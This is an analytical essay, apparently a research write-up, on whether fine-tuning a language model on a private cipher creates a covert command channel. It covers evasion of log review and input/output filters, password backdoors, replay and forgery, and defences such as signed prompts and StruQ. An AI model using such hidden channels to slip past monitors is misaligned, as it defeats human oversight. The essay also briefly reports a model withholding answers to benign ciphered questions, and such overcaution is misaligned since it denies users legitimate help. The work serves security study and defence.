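| Unseen instruction | Booking and cancelling rooms | "List the rooms that are free on Friday" |
| New argument | Bookings for Monday and Wednesday | "Book a room for Tuesday" |
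| Combined steps | Booking rooms; separately, writing to colleagues | "Book a room and write to Maria with its number" |
| Several turns | Single messages with single replies | "Make it an hour later", sent after a booking |
| Tools | Replies in text only | "Add the meeting to the calendar", with access to the calendar program |

The combined-steps test is stricter than it may seem, because a model that has seen every word of an instruction in cipher can still fail if it has memorised whole phrases. The best test would use combinations held out of training. For instance, the model could be trained on booking a room for every day and on cancelling for every day except Thursday, then asked to cancel Thursday's room.

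### Unseen instructions

Published results are strongest on the first of these tests. Li and colleagues wrote 100 harmless requests to match their harmful ones. These are open-ended instructions, such as writing an article on protecting endangered species. A response counted as a success only if a person judged that it carried out the request coherently. In cipher, GPT-4.1 mini succeeded on 98.3% of the requests, Llama3-8B on 87.3%, Gemma-7B on 85.0% and Qwen2.5-7B on 83.7%.

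If ciphertext were only a disguised trigger for one fixed response, nearly all of these would have failed. A strict lookup table would also have failed on any request it didn't contain. A model could do better with a looser table that matched each new message to the most similar one from training. Li and colleagues' result doesn't entirely rule this out, because the models were trained on ciphered requests from the collection on which the harmless ones were based, so openings like "write an article on" were probably familiar. But the topics were new, and a model can't write coherently about protecting endangered species without reading at least that part of the message.

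As a second measure, Li and colleagues gave each model 100 questions from each of three standard tests: MMLU (general knowledge), ARC-Challenge (school science) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). None of the questions had appeared in training. The table shows the percentage each model answered correctly in cipher, with its plaintext score in brackets.

| Model | Learned the cipher by | General knowledge | School science | Arithmetic |
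|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | fine-tuning | 41.7 (42.3) | 72.7 (69.7) | 64.3 (67.0) |
| Llama3-70B | fine-tuning | 67 (66) | 77 (80) | 73 (75) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | fine-tuning | 40.0 (54.7) | 68.3 (75.0) | 4.7 (75.0) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | fine-tuning | 53.0 (62.7) | 90.0 (89.0) | 88.0 (83.0) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | prompt | 83 (89) | 99 (97) | 96 (97) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | prompt | 59 (90) | 93 (98) | 90 (95) |

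Before training, Llama3-8B and GPT-4.1 mini scored zero in cipher on all three tests. Guessing on four-option questions would score about 25%, so GPT-4.1 mini's 90% in school science after training means it was reading both the questions and the options.

The fine-tuned models wrote out each question in plain English before answering, which would reveal a secret instruction. The versions of Llama3-8B and Gemma-7B that answered directly are therefore more relevant. In cipher, this Llama scored 48.7% in general knowledge, 75.3% in science and 70.3% in arithmetic, and this Gemma scored 44.0%, 83.3% and 65.7%. All six scores were higher than with the translation step. Li and colleagues suspect that some of the gain comes from answers based on an incomplete reading of the question, but a model doesn't seem to need the visible translation.

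Claude 4 Sonnet scored low in general knowledge for a different reason. It often withheld a direct answer to ciphered multiple-choice questions or asked for clarification, even though it could read them. For someone relying on the channel, this is nearly as unhelpful as a model that can't read the cipher.

In *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, a fine-tuned GPT-4 followed 99% of the encoded requests in a held-out test set. *Cordyceps* (2026) reports that a hiding scheme learned in training can carry arbitrary instructions. Together with the harmless results, these findings show that ciphered fine-tuning can produce a command channel for single requests that the model answers in text, rather than only a backdoor with a disguised trigger.

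### Arguments and combinations

An instruction is only useful if the model reads its details correctly. The arithmetic problems partly test this, since each has its own quantities and misreading one spoils the answer. But in the examples that Li and colleagues print, the cipher replaces letters and leaves digits alone. A model could therefore see "Tuesday" enciphered and "12" unenciphered, so high arithmetic scores don't show that it can read an enciphered number. Models can also get names wrong, as when Llama3-8B turned "Kalinda" into "Kallique".

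Qwen2.5-7B could often follow the gist of a ciphered instruction without getting the details right. After the same training, it followed 83.7% of the harmless ciphered instructions but solved only 4.7% of the ciphered arithmetic problems, against 75.0% in plaintext. Someone sending it ciphered commands could probably get an article on roughly the right subject, but couldn't rely on it for a calculation. Nobody seems to have published a test that changes one argument at a time (a day, a name, a sum of money) and measures how often the model gets it right.

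No published test seems to cover combined instructions either. A word problem takes several steps of reasoning, but it is still one request of a familiar kind. The best indirect evidence is about how models process a cipher. If a model translates the cipher internally and then works normally, it should handle a new combination of steps, such as "book a room and write to Maria", about as well in cipher as in English, without special training for it.

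The layer experiments on Llama3-8B only partly support this idea. When Li and colleagues kept the fine-tuning adjustments active in only the first eight layers, the model could still restore 48.7% of the ciphered questions to English, but it answered only 17.3% of them correctly, compared with 57.0% when all the adjustments were active. Reading the cipher was evidently not enough, and the later layers also had to adapt. They adapted while the model practised particular kinds of task, so they might work less well for a kind it had never practised in cipher.

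Models can at least compose freely in the cipher. Li and colleagues decoded the replies of the three commercial models that had learned the cipher from the prompt, and measured what share of the words had also appeared in the ciphered input. The share was 19.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, 14.9% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 13.8% for GPT-5.3 Instant, so the models had enciphered most of the words in their replies themselves.

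### Several turns and tools

The only multi-turn results are about refusal. On the three-turn Red Queen test, Llama3-8B's compliance in cipher rose from zero before training to 15.3% after harmless training, which suggests that it could follow a ciphered conversation at least some of the time. But a low compliance rate is hard to interpret, because a model that refuses and a model that can't follow the conversation both count as not complying. A multi-turn test with harmless requests would be easier to interpret. For instance, after making a booking in cipher, the user could write "make it an hour later", also in cipher, and the tester would check the time of the booking. No such result appears to have been published.

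*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports that triggers made of ordinary words can reliably make a backdoored agent use its tools, but such an agent carries out an action that somebody chose during training. There seems to be no published test of whether a model could read an enciphered instruction it had never seen, choose the right tool and fill in the details correctly.

Tool use could well be the hardest of the five tests. A reader can forgive a slightly wrong name in an article, but an email program can't deliver a message to "Kallique", and a calendar needs the right date in the right format. Tool use also takes many steps, and errors accumulate. If a model had an independent 95% chance of reading each enciphered instruction correctly, it would get through ten in a row only about 60% of the time. At 98.3%, GPT-4.1 mini's success rate with harmless requests, it would do so about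 84% of the time. But an agent can check its work, and might notice that the address book has no Kallique and pick Kalinda instead.

### A password does the same in plain English

There is a much simpler way to get a general channel. Choose a secret password w and train the model so that

f(w, m) = do(m), for any instruction m,

where m is in plain English. The right-hand side is the same as for the command channel, and no cipher is involved.

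Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, showed that one secret word can make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, including requests that were not in its training data. They compare the word to "sudo", a Unix command that runs whatever follows it as an administrator. Most earlier backdoors in language models served a specific purpose, such as making the model speak badly of a chosen person or company.

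*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* also describes this design, in which a model will "comply with any request" on receiving a password. *Secretly loyal AIs threat vectors and mitigation strategies* doesn't count this as a secret loyalty, because the model only stops refusing and doesn't scheme on its own.

A password can control ability as well as willingness. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. They wanted to know whether evaluators could uncover abilities that a model was hiding. Their training set joined two kinds of pair:

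(x, weak answer to x) and (w + x + w, strong answer to x).

Here x is an ordinary problem, with the password w placed before and after it. In the coding version, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to imitate the poor answers of a 1-billion-parameter model unless the prompt contained the password. The other tasks were mathematics, multiple-choice questions, explaining mistakes in code, and a toy exercise in combining functions. Greenblatt and colleagues measured performance on problems kept out of training, so the password switched on a general ability to solve that type of problem rather than retrieving stored answers.

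A password is still a single trigger, since it carries 1 bit and the instruction that follows carries the other 60 to 90. This is a serious objection to treating ciphered fine-tuning as the source of the channel. A harmless instruction does not even need the password, because any commercial assistant will try to book a room for Tuesday if a user asks it to. The general ability to follow instructions comes from instruction tuning, which every such assistant has already had. Ciphered fine-tuning adds another way to give the model instructions.

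The objection seems right about generality. It also helps explain why ciphered requests succeed so often and why small models can learn to follow them.

Still, a password changes what a model will do or can do, while a cipher changes what it can read. Ciphered training can also have a large side effect on compliance. Even when the training data is harmless, it can leave a model much more likely to comply in cipher than in English. In either case, someone who wanted reliable obedience would have to train for it.

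The two may also differ in how easily an evaluator can expose them. Greenblatt and colleagues could often recover most of a locked ability without the password by fine-tuning the model on good answers. One example was often enough for tasks with long answers, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on one task could also unlock others that had different passwords. This works because the evaluator can write a good answer in plain English and the model can already produce more like it. Nobody appears to have tried the same method on a private cipher, but it probably wouldn't reveal one, because the model already answers at full ability in English and an evaluator without the key can't write examples in the cipher.

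### What a reader of the logs would see

The natural reply to the objection is that a cipher conceals the instruction. If a company logs its model's conversations, anyone reading the log could see a password and the plain instruction that came with it. With a cipher, the log would contain only the ciphertext.

The advantage of a cipher over a universal password is clearest after something has gone wrong. Suppose that a meeting room has been booked every Tuesday for months and nobody knows why. If the orders were in plain English after a password, an investigator could search the logs for "book a room" and notice that each order began with the same odd phrase. The investigator could then try that phrase with other requests and, because it works with any request, expose the whole channel. If the orders were in cipher, an investigator who found "mjjz q wjjc" would have good reason to be suspicious,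 but couldn't read the order or send a new one without working out the key.

Before anything goes wrong, a password used with readable orders may be harder to notice than ciphered orders. Readable orders are a liability mainly when their content is suspicious. "Book a room for Tuesday" attracts no attention in an office assistant's logs, while a line of scrambled letters does. The password could also be inconspicuous, such as a common phrase or a few words spread over a conversation, as in the scattered triggers that *You Are the Trigger* mentions.

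A sender could get both advantages by hiding the ciphertext in innocent prose, but the message would be longer. With the first-letter method of the shopping note, the instruction about Maria would need 48 words of coherent cover text.

Separate filters are a stronger reason to use a cipher rather than a password. Many providers run classifiers that check messages before the model sees them and replies before the user does. These classifiers can read a plain instruction that follows a password trained into the model, but not one written in a private cipher. They can still block text because it is unreadable, and something like this may explain the empty answers that Li and colleagues got from the newer Claude models. A provider that blocked all unreadable text would also block some legitimate messages, such as those containing compressed data or rare languages.

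Neither design hides the actions the model takes in response to an instruction. A ciphered reply can keep a whole conversation private, but a calendar booking made on a ciphered instruction still appears in plain English.

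## How secret and how exclusive the channel is

An investigator who finds "mjjz q wjjc tjw nghbxqp" in a log can't read it immediately, but whoever planted the channel would want more from the cipher than that. Cryptographers distinguish three properties. Confidentiality means outsiders can't read the orders. Authentication means only the key holder can give them. Key control means the key holder can keep the key from spreading, change it, and withdraw it from anyone who should no longer have it.

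A system can have confidentiality, authenticity or key control without the other two. Encrypting a message without authenticating it hides the contents, but the recipient can't be sure who wrote it. A digital signature lets the recipient verify the sender, but anyone can read the message if it isn't also encrypted. Even a strong cipher gives poor key control if many people have the key and it can't be replaced.

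### How many letters give the key away

A substitution cipher has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, but English is so predictable that very few of them turn a given ciphertext into anything readable. In 1949 Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, worked out how much ciphertext it takes before only one sensible reading is left. He called this length the unicity distance. If H(K) is the size of the key in bits and D is the redundancy of the language in bits per letter, the unicity distance is roughly

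U = H(K) / D.

For a substitution cipher, H(K) is log₂(26!), or about 88.4 bits. A letter could carry log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits, but a letter of English carries only about 1.5, so D is about 3.2 bits. That gives

U ≈ 88.4 / 3.2 ≈ 28 letters.

If English carries only 1 bit per letter, as some estimates suggest, the answer falls to 24. Shannon also did a more careful calculation, allowing for short messages using only part of the table, and got about 27. This agreed with experience of real cryptograms, where 30 letters nearly always had a single solution and 20 usually had several that were easy to find.

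The booking is still ambiguous, as expected with only 19 letters. The table shows two readings of it, each from a consistent set of letter substitutions, and what each set produces when applied to a second order.

| | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext | mjjz q wjjc tjw nghbxqp | qbz tjw nhq |
| With the real key | book a room for Tuesday | ask for tea |
| With a wrong key | keep a beet web journal | arp web jua |

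An investigator with only the first order couldn't rule out the beet journal. With the second order, the investigator has 28 letters in total, which is enough to expose the wrong key.

Shannon's figure assumes unlimited time for trying keys. Ordinary methods, such as counting letters and guessing that the most common one stands for e, need more text, and *Covert Malicious Finetuning* puts the practical requirement on the order of 100 characters. Two instructions as long as the one about Maria would be enough. A model that replies in cipher provides much more text, since even a short article runs to thousands of characters. The provider that did the training also has the training examples, and if these include translations into plain English, as they did in Li and colleagues' main experiments, it can read the table directly from them.

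Hiding the ciphertext in innocent prose may stop anyone from looking for it. Shannon left this kind of concealment out of his theory because he considered it mainly a psychological problem. He also assumed that the enemy knows which system the sender is using, because a sender "must expect his system to be found out eventually". If a message is hidden in the first letters of words, anyone who thinks to check those letters can read it, unless the sender also enciphered it.

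A learned substitution cipher hides instructions from automatic filters and from people who see only one or two messages, but it does little to hide them from an investigator who has a long log and a reason to be suspicious.

### Stronger ciphers

Adding more tables would only delay the investigator. A cipher that cycled through ten random tables would have 884 bits of key, and the same formula gives a unicity distance of about 280 letters. Shannon proved that perfect secrecy, in which the ciphertext reveals nothing about the message, requires at least as much key as message, so a model with fixed weights, which can store only a finite key, can't maintain it indefinitely.

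Modern ciphers such as AES are secure because finding the key would take more computing power than anyone has, even though 40 letters of encrypted English are enough in principle to determine a 128-bit key. A model that could learn to compute such a cipher would get the same protection.

The benchmark in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* originally included two somewhat stronger ciphers, a simplified version of RSA and an autokey cipher. The researchers dropped both because the fine-tuned model couldn't produce usable encrypted text in them.

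RSA treats a piece of text as a number, raises it to a fixed power, and keeps the remainder after dividing by another fixed number. An autokey cipher shifts each letter by an amount that depends on an earlier letter of the message. With "d" as the starting key, "book" becomes "epcy". The d moves b three places to e, the b moves the first o one place to p, and the first o moves the second one fourteen places to c. The double letter has disappeared, which makes the message harder to crack but also makes the cipher harder for a model to learn. A model can learn the new spelling of common words under a substitution table, where o always becomes j, but under an autokey cipher o can become any letter, and one mistake in deciphering causes errors in other letters further on.

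*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) gives a more general reason, which is that nearly all cryptography uses exact arithmetic in rigid mathematical structures. Neural networks, like any other system that learns from noisy data, don't easily express such operations. A model can misread a name in a substitution cipher and still follow most of the message, but a nearly correct number is useless in RSA.

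The failure is weak evidence, since the researchers mention it in one sentence and give no scores. A larger model might well handle an autokey cipher, which people have used with pencil and paper since the sixteenth century. A model that can run code could also use AES, but the key and the decrypted instruction would pass through a program, where the owner could log them.

### Orders from the wrong person

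Anyone who recovers the substitution table from old orders can also use it to write new ones, such as "nqzh q mwhqz", which tells the model to take a break. The model cannot distinguish an investigator's ciphertext from the original sender's, because the two would be identical.

An outsider can send some orders without the table. In a replay, the outsider copies "mjjz q wjjc tjw nghbxqp" from the log and sends it again, and the model books another room for Tuesday. Using a model doesn't change its weights, so unless the application around it keeps a record, the model has no way to detect the repeat. An outsider can also cut old orders into words and recombine them. "Mjjz nhq", made from the two orders above, means "book tea".

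The usual defence against replay is to put a date or a serial number inside each message. A model could perhaps learn to ignore orders with an old date, but anyone with the cipher table could encipher a new order with today's date.

Cryptographers prevent forgery with digital signatures. The sender uses a secret signing key to produce a different signature for each message. A linked verification key, which can be public, lets anyone check a signature but not make one. A computer that stores only the verification key can recognise genuine orders, and a thief who copies everything on it still can't forge one. A model that could check signatures would therefore give whoever holds the signing key exclusive use of the channel, even if other people had the weights.

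### What training can install

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on the rules that an attacker can put into a model through examples. Let V be the rule that decides which messages activate the hidden behaviour, so that V(x) is 1 if message x should activate it and 0 if not. The attacker trains the model on a sample S of messages labelled according to V. Now define

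h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x),

where Train(S) is the trained model and B records whether it activates on x. If the training has worked, h_S gives nearly the same answers as V. In other words, the attacker's training procedure is also a method for learning V from examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples can run it too.

Any rule that training can install in a model is also easy enough for a defender to learn. Including a secret key in the rule doesn't change this, because the model can learn the key only from the same training labels.

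Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each message was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, the model had to respond if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, it had to multiply each number by its own secret weight, add the results, divide by 1,024, and respond if the remainder was at least 512. The next table shows how accurately the attacker's model applied each rule to new messages, and how accurately the defender's model predicted the rule after training on the same number of examples. Guessing would score 50%.

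| Model | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

Both rules had a secret key, and neither gave the attacker an advantage of more than three points. With the hard rule, the attacker's models still got 82% to 87% of their training messages right, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule.

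The proof assumes the defender has a representative set of labelled examples, which may be hard to get in practice. Kaneko also tested a defender who had only the backdoored model. This defender used an existing search method to propose likely triggers, then labelled them by watching how the model responded. For rules that required several particular strings to appear together, this worked with up to eight strings, although larger sets needed more examples, and it mostly failed with ten. An investigator without logs might have similar trouble with a cipher, since a 26-letter table is a lot to find by search, but a log of old orders would provide examples.

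Kaneko's theorem is about recovering a rule, which doesn't always let someone give orders. Anyone who recovers the rule of a substitution cipher can write orders in it, but knowing how to check a digital signature doesn't let someone forge one, so the verification key can be public. The theorem therefore doesn't by itself rule out a model that learns from examples to check signatures. The experiment makes such a model look unlikely, though, because fine-tuning made no progress on the hard rule, which needs only 16 multiplications, a sum and a remainder. Checking a real signature takes far more exact arithmetic of this kind.

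### Checks built into the weights

These limits apply to someone who supplies examples, such as the customer of a fine-tuning API. Someone who can set the weights directly or tamper with the training software has other options. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two results about what such a person could do. Its example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval classifier.

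In the first result, the company adds a signature check that runs alongside the classifier and overrides its decision when an application carries a valid signature. The proof assumes, as most cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Under that assumption, nobody without the signing key can find an application on which the altered classifier and the original disagree, and seeing signed applications doesn't help anyone sign a new one. Both guarantees apply to people who can only query the classifier. Someone who reads the weights still can't find an application that triggers the check, but may well notice the check itself.

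In the second result, the backdoor is hidden even from people who have the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the procedure's random numbers. No efficient test can then distinguish the resulting model from an honest one, assuming that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The newer encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers rest on similar assumptions. This version has poor authentication because the same secret change works on every application, so anyone who has seen it once can use it on any other.

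Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a natural training procedure could have a backdoor that is both invisible in the weights and usable only by the key holder. The invisible version covers only networks with a single layer of random weights drawn from a known distribution, as *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out. In later work on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions directly into the weights in 2024, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extended the invisible version to image classifiers.

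In principle, someone who controls the weights could combine a constructed signature check with a learned ability to follow instructions. There seems to be no published example of a language model that accepts arbitrary instructions through such a check.

Conventional software can easily check signatures, as a 2024 backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression package found on many Linux systems, showed. Someone who had become a maintainer of the package planted code that could take over a server through its remote login program. Patrakov (2024) reposted Filippo Valsorda's early analysis in the mailing-list thread *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. Valsorda found that the code checked each command's signature against a fixed public key and resumed normal operation if the signature was wrong, so defenders couldn't reliably find affected servers by scanning the network.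 According to *XZ backdoor*, Kaspersky's analysis on Securelist, the signature also covered a fingerprint of the particular server, so a captured command couldn't be replayed to another. The commands were less well protected from being read, because the key for decrypting them came from the public key inside the program. Someone who took the program apart could read captured commands but couldn't write new ones, whereas someone who solves a model's substitution cipher can do both.

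### A key inside the weights

Fine-tuning stores the cipher table in the weights, so every copy of the model includes it. To give a colleague a model that works normally in English but lacks the cipher, the sender has to use a version from before the training. Anyone who steals the model, or downloads it if the company publishes it, also gets the channel.

An outsider may not need a copy of the codebook, because anyone with access to the model can try to use it to decode messages. Llama3-8B learned to restore most ciphered questions to English, so an investigator with ordinary access to such a model could paste in a line from the log and ask what it means. A model trained only to answer in cipher might be worse at translating, but the investigator could still change one letter in a partly solved order, send it back and see whether the model responds sensibly.

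Changing the key means fine-tuning again with a new table, and earlier copies of the model will still respond to the old one. The retrained model might too. Nobody seems to have measured whether a model forgets its first cipher when it learns a second.

Withdrawing the key from one person is harder still. When an employee leaves, a company can cancel their account in seconds without affecting anyone else's. But if five people share a learned cipher and one leaves, the other four need a new table and a retrained model. Giving each person a separate table would avoid this only if the model could learn five ciphers and later unlearn one without affecting the others. A table kept in the prompt would be easy to replace, but a monitor could read it there.

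The model's owner has an advantage over the sender because the owner can restore the weights from before the fine-tuning. This also works against a constructed backdoor, if a clean version exists. Further training may not remove the backdoor, since Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a network can be rebuilt, at a similar size and with the same behaviour, so that more training by the standard method doesn't change it.

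### Signed commands

A code that only authorised people can use also has a legitimate purpose, which is to help protect models from prompt injection attacks. For example, if a model is summarising a user's emails and one of them contains the sentence "delete all emails", the model may obey it, because it receives the user's request and the email as one stream of text.

*Signed-Prompt* (Suo, 2024) proposes that the model accept sensitive commands only in a special form. Before the user's own commands reach the model, a separate program called the encoder replaces "delete" with a string that hardly ever occurs in natural language, such as "toeowx". When the model receives "toeowx", it outputs the formal command that performs the deletion. When it receives the ordinary word, from any source, it outputs a different command that only produces an error.

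Suo built the encoder by prompting GPT-4. It correctly replaced every direct or reworded request to delete a file, in several languages, and 96.67% of those that only implied it, such as "I want this file disappear". Suo made two versions of the model that received the commands, one by prompting GPT-4 and the other by fine-tuning ChatGLM-6B, a small open model. No unsigned command from a simulated attacker succeeded against either version. The prompted version carried out every signed command, while the fine-tuned one carried out 86.67% of direct commands, 73.34% of those in other languages, and all of the reworded and implied ones.

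Signed-Prompt is not designed to keep instructions confidential. "Please toeowx this file" is readable apart from one word, and a reader can infer that word from the context. This doesn't matter for its purpose, because the user has no reason to hide the request from the company that runs the assistant.

Authentication does matter, but "signed" is misleading here because "toeowx" is a password. It is the same each time and works with any file, whereas a digital signature is different for every message. Suo acknowledges that the protection depends on the word not leaking. Someone who saw a single signed command could replay it, or put the word into an email and have the assistant delete something else. The attackers in the test didn't know the word, so their zero success rate shows that the models ignored unsigned commands, but the test didn't measure whether an outsider could obtain the password.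 In the prompted version, the word is part of the model's instructions, and an attacker could inject a request to repeat them.

The method also relies on the encoder seeing only what the user wrote. If the application also passed the incoming email through the encoder, the encoder would sign the attacker's command. So conventional software has to separate the user's words from everyone else's before the model is involved.

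Key control is better than in a learned cipher, at least in the prompted version. Suo suggests that each user could have a separate set of signed words, and changing a set would only require editing two prompts. In the fine-tuned version, the key has the same problem as any other key stored in the weights.

*StruQ*, another defence, replaces the secret word with markers that only the application can insert. According to the survey *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (2025), StruQ puts the command and the data into a fixed format, filters any copies of the markers out of the data, and uses a model tuned to follow only the command. An attacker who knows the markers gains nothing by typing them, because the filter deletes them, but the defence still depends on the model following only the command. In tests on Llama and Mistral models, StruQ cut the success rate of handwritten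 attacks to less than 2%. Computer-optimised attacks still succeeded 58% of the time, down from 97%.

A command as serious as deleting files can carry a real signature if a program outside the model checks it. The user's device would hold the signing key, and the program that deletes files would refuse any command without a valid signature and a fresh serial number. The company could replace or cancel a user's key without changing the model, and stealing the weights would not let anyone delete files. The user would need to sign the exact command the program is about to run, not the sentence they typed, because a signature on "clear my Tuesday" would still be valid if the model took it to mean deleting the calendar.

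## What the training costs in capability

After ciphered fine-tuning, a model may work poorly in cipher and make more mistakes in plain English. The training itself can also take resources. Poor work in cipher mostly affects the sender, who might get a room booked for the wrong day, while mistakes in English may make the model's owner suspicious.

### Measuring the loss

The simplest way to measure lost ability is retention, which compares the trained model with the original:

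R = score after training / original model's score in plaintext.

Retention is a model's score on a test after training divided by its score on the same test in English before training. A model that scored 80% in English before training and scores 60% in cipher afterwards has a cipher retention of 75%. Plaintext retention uses the English score after training instead. The baseline is in English even for cipher retention because a model usually can't read a private cipher at all before training.

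Multiple-choice questions can make retention look much better than it is, because a model can score points by guessing. In *AlienLM*, Kim and Kang (2026) trained models to work in encoded text so that customers could use a commercial model without showing the provider their messages. Llama 3 8B kept 36% of its average score in one of the encodings, a character-level cipher, but it did no better than guessing on the multiple-choice tests and got none of the arithmetic problems right.

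### Llama3-8B and GPT-4.1 mini

Li and colleagues tested two models before and after they learned a letter-substitution cipher. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly, with retention in brackets.

| Model and test | Original | Plaintext after training | Cipher after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, general knowledge (MMLU) | 50.7 | 42.3 (83%) | 41.7 (82%) |
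| Llama3-8B, school science (ARC-Challenge) | 84.3 | 69.7 (83%) | 72.7 (86%) |
| Llama3-8B, arithmetic (GSM8K) | 77.7 | 67.0 (86%) | 64.3 (83%) |
| GPT-4.1 mini, general knowledge | 79.3 | 62.7 (79%) | 53.0 (67%) |
| GPT-4.1 mini, school science | 90.7 | 89.0 (98%) | 90.0 (99%) |
| GPT-4.1 mini, arithmetic | 85.7 | 83.0 (97%) | 88.0 (103%) |

After training, Llama3-8B scored about a sixth lower on every test, in both English and cipher. Its average over the three tests fell from 70.9% in English before training to 59.7% in English and 59.6% in cipher.

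The loss in English may have less to do with the cipher than with the lack of English in the training. Every instruction in Llama's training set was in cipher, so the model had no practice at responding to English prompts during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the same model on the same examples in plain English would be a good check. Li and colleagues rejected that comparison for their study of refusals because a model trained in English can't read ciphered requests, but it would be the right one for capability. In a similar comparison with different training data, Kim and Kang found that ordinary fine-tuning lowered the average score of Llama 3 8B from 64.8% to 62.4%, a retention of 96%. If that result is a fair guide, most of Llama's loss in the table came from the ciphered training rather than from fine-tuning itself.

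GPT-4.1 mini lost a lot of general knowledge and almost nothing else. Unlike Llama's, its training set included the harmful tenth of the data, so its losses don't come purely from learning to read the cipher. General knowledge also suffered more than average in all four models that Kim and Kang trained. The test covers law, medicine and many other subjects with their own vocabulary, and a model has little chance to learn the encoded form of a technical term that rarely appears in its training data. That would help explain the score in cipher, but not why GPT-4.1 mini's score also fell by 16.6 points in English.

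Each test has only 100 questions, so Llama's nine-point fall in general knowledge might be partly due to chance. Chance is much less likely to explain Llama's falls of 9 to 13 points across all three tests, or GPT-4.1 mini's fall of 26 points. GPT-4.1 mini's gain in arithmetic was only two or three questions, which could easily be chance.

The scores in cipher may also overstate the models' general ability in cipher. About 70% of the ordinary training examples were questions of the same kinds as those in the three tests, although the test questions were new. A model might keep less of its ability on work it had never practised in cipher, such as drafting a contract.

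### The headline gap leaves out part of the loss

Li and colleagues summarise GPT-4.1 mini's results as only limited degradation, with a gap of 9.7 points in general knowledge. This is the difference between the model's plaintext and cipher scores after training (62.7% and 53.0%). For their main question, whether refusals carry over from English to cipher as well as ability does, it makes sense to compare the same trained model in two forms of text. But the comparison leaves out anything that the model lost in both. Measured against the original model, the loss is

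79.3 − 53.0 = (79.3 − 62.7) + (62.7 − 53.0) = 16.6 + 9.7 = 26.3 points.

After training, the model kept 79% of its original English score. Its cipher score was 85% of that reduced score, or 67% of the original. Comparing the cipher score with the original English score matters even more for Llama3-8B. Its English and cipher scores on general knowledge differ by only 0.6 points after training, but the cipher score is 9.0 points below its English score before training.

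The published gaps also don't show which score was higher. When a tenth of Llama3-8B's training examples were harmful, its school science score after training was 57.3% in English and 72.3% in cipher. The 15.0-point gap is large because the model had lost 27 points in English, but it is published as if the cipher had made the model worse.

Translating each question into English first also lowers the scores. The figures for Llama3-8B in the table include that step, and any question the model failed to translate counted as wrong. In cipher, the version that answered directly retained 96% of its general knowledge score, 89% of its school science score and 90% of its arithmetic score. These figures may be more useful to someone using the channel, who would probably care more about getting the right answer than about whether the model could translate the question.

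### Uneven losses

An average score can hide a near-total failure on one kind of task, such as Qwen2.5-7B's 4.7% on ciphered arithmetic. The score was similarly low in all three runs. The model doesn't seem to have a general problem with arithmetic in encoded text. When Kim and Kang trained it on an encoding that replaces whole tokens, it scored 75.2% on the same arithmetic test, slightly above its original 73.1%. The failure probably comes from how the model learned this particular letter cipher, and the other published scores don't predict it.

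Retention also depends on the cipher. The next table shows how much capability Llama3-8B retains in each of three ciphers, all taught with the same amount of training and the same harmful examples, which made up a tenth of the training data.

| Cipher | General knowledge | School science | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One letter for each letter | 73% | 86% | 83% |
| Two letters for each letter | 57% | 65% | 69% |
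| Codes of varying length | 56% | 73% | 78% |

The longer codes lowered scores more on every test, but the results varied a lot between runs. For the cipher that replaces each letter with two, school science scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, so the same training could produce a usable channel on one attempt and a poor one on the next.

Long documents may be harder than short questions. Kim and Kang asked three models to summarise government reports in their whole-token encoding, and scored the summaries by overlap with reference summaries. Llama 3 8B kept 81% of its original score, about the same as its average on the standard tests. Gemma 2 9B kept 73%, and Qwen 2.5 7B, which had done so well at arithmetic, kept only 49%.

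A model loses even more capability when it is taught several encodings, which would be necessary if a sender used a separate key for each person. When Kim and Kang trained Llama 3 8B on five encodings at once, its average retention was 64%, compared with 79% when they trained a separate copy for each encoding. Its general knowledge fell almost to the level of guessing. The shared model presumably had less practice with each encoding, so longer training might narrow the difference.

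### Larger models and more examples

Early evidence suggested that only a large model could learn a private cipher well. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, GPT-4 scored 80.5% on ciphered ARC-Challenge questions in 2024, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model, scored close to chance. GPT-4 still lost considerable capability when working in cipher, performing slightly worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo did in plain English.

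The minimum size seems to have come down since then. Llama3-8B scored 72.7% in cipher on a sample of questions from the same test. The ciphers and the training differed, so it is hard to tell how much of the change comes from better small models. All four of Kim and Kang's models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, failed on their character-level cipher. That cipher replaced digits and punctuation as well as letters, whereas Li and colleagues left digits unchanged and trained their models on many test-style questions.

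Among models that do learn a cipher, larger ones still appear to lose less capability. *Trojan-Speak* (Sel, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest models it tested kept over 90% of their scores after ciphered fine-tuning, while the smallest kept little more than half on hard science questions, scoring no better than guessing.

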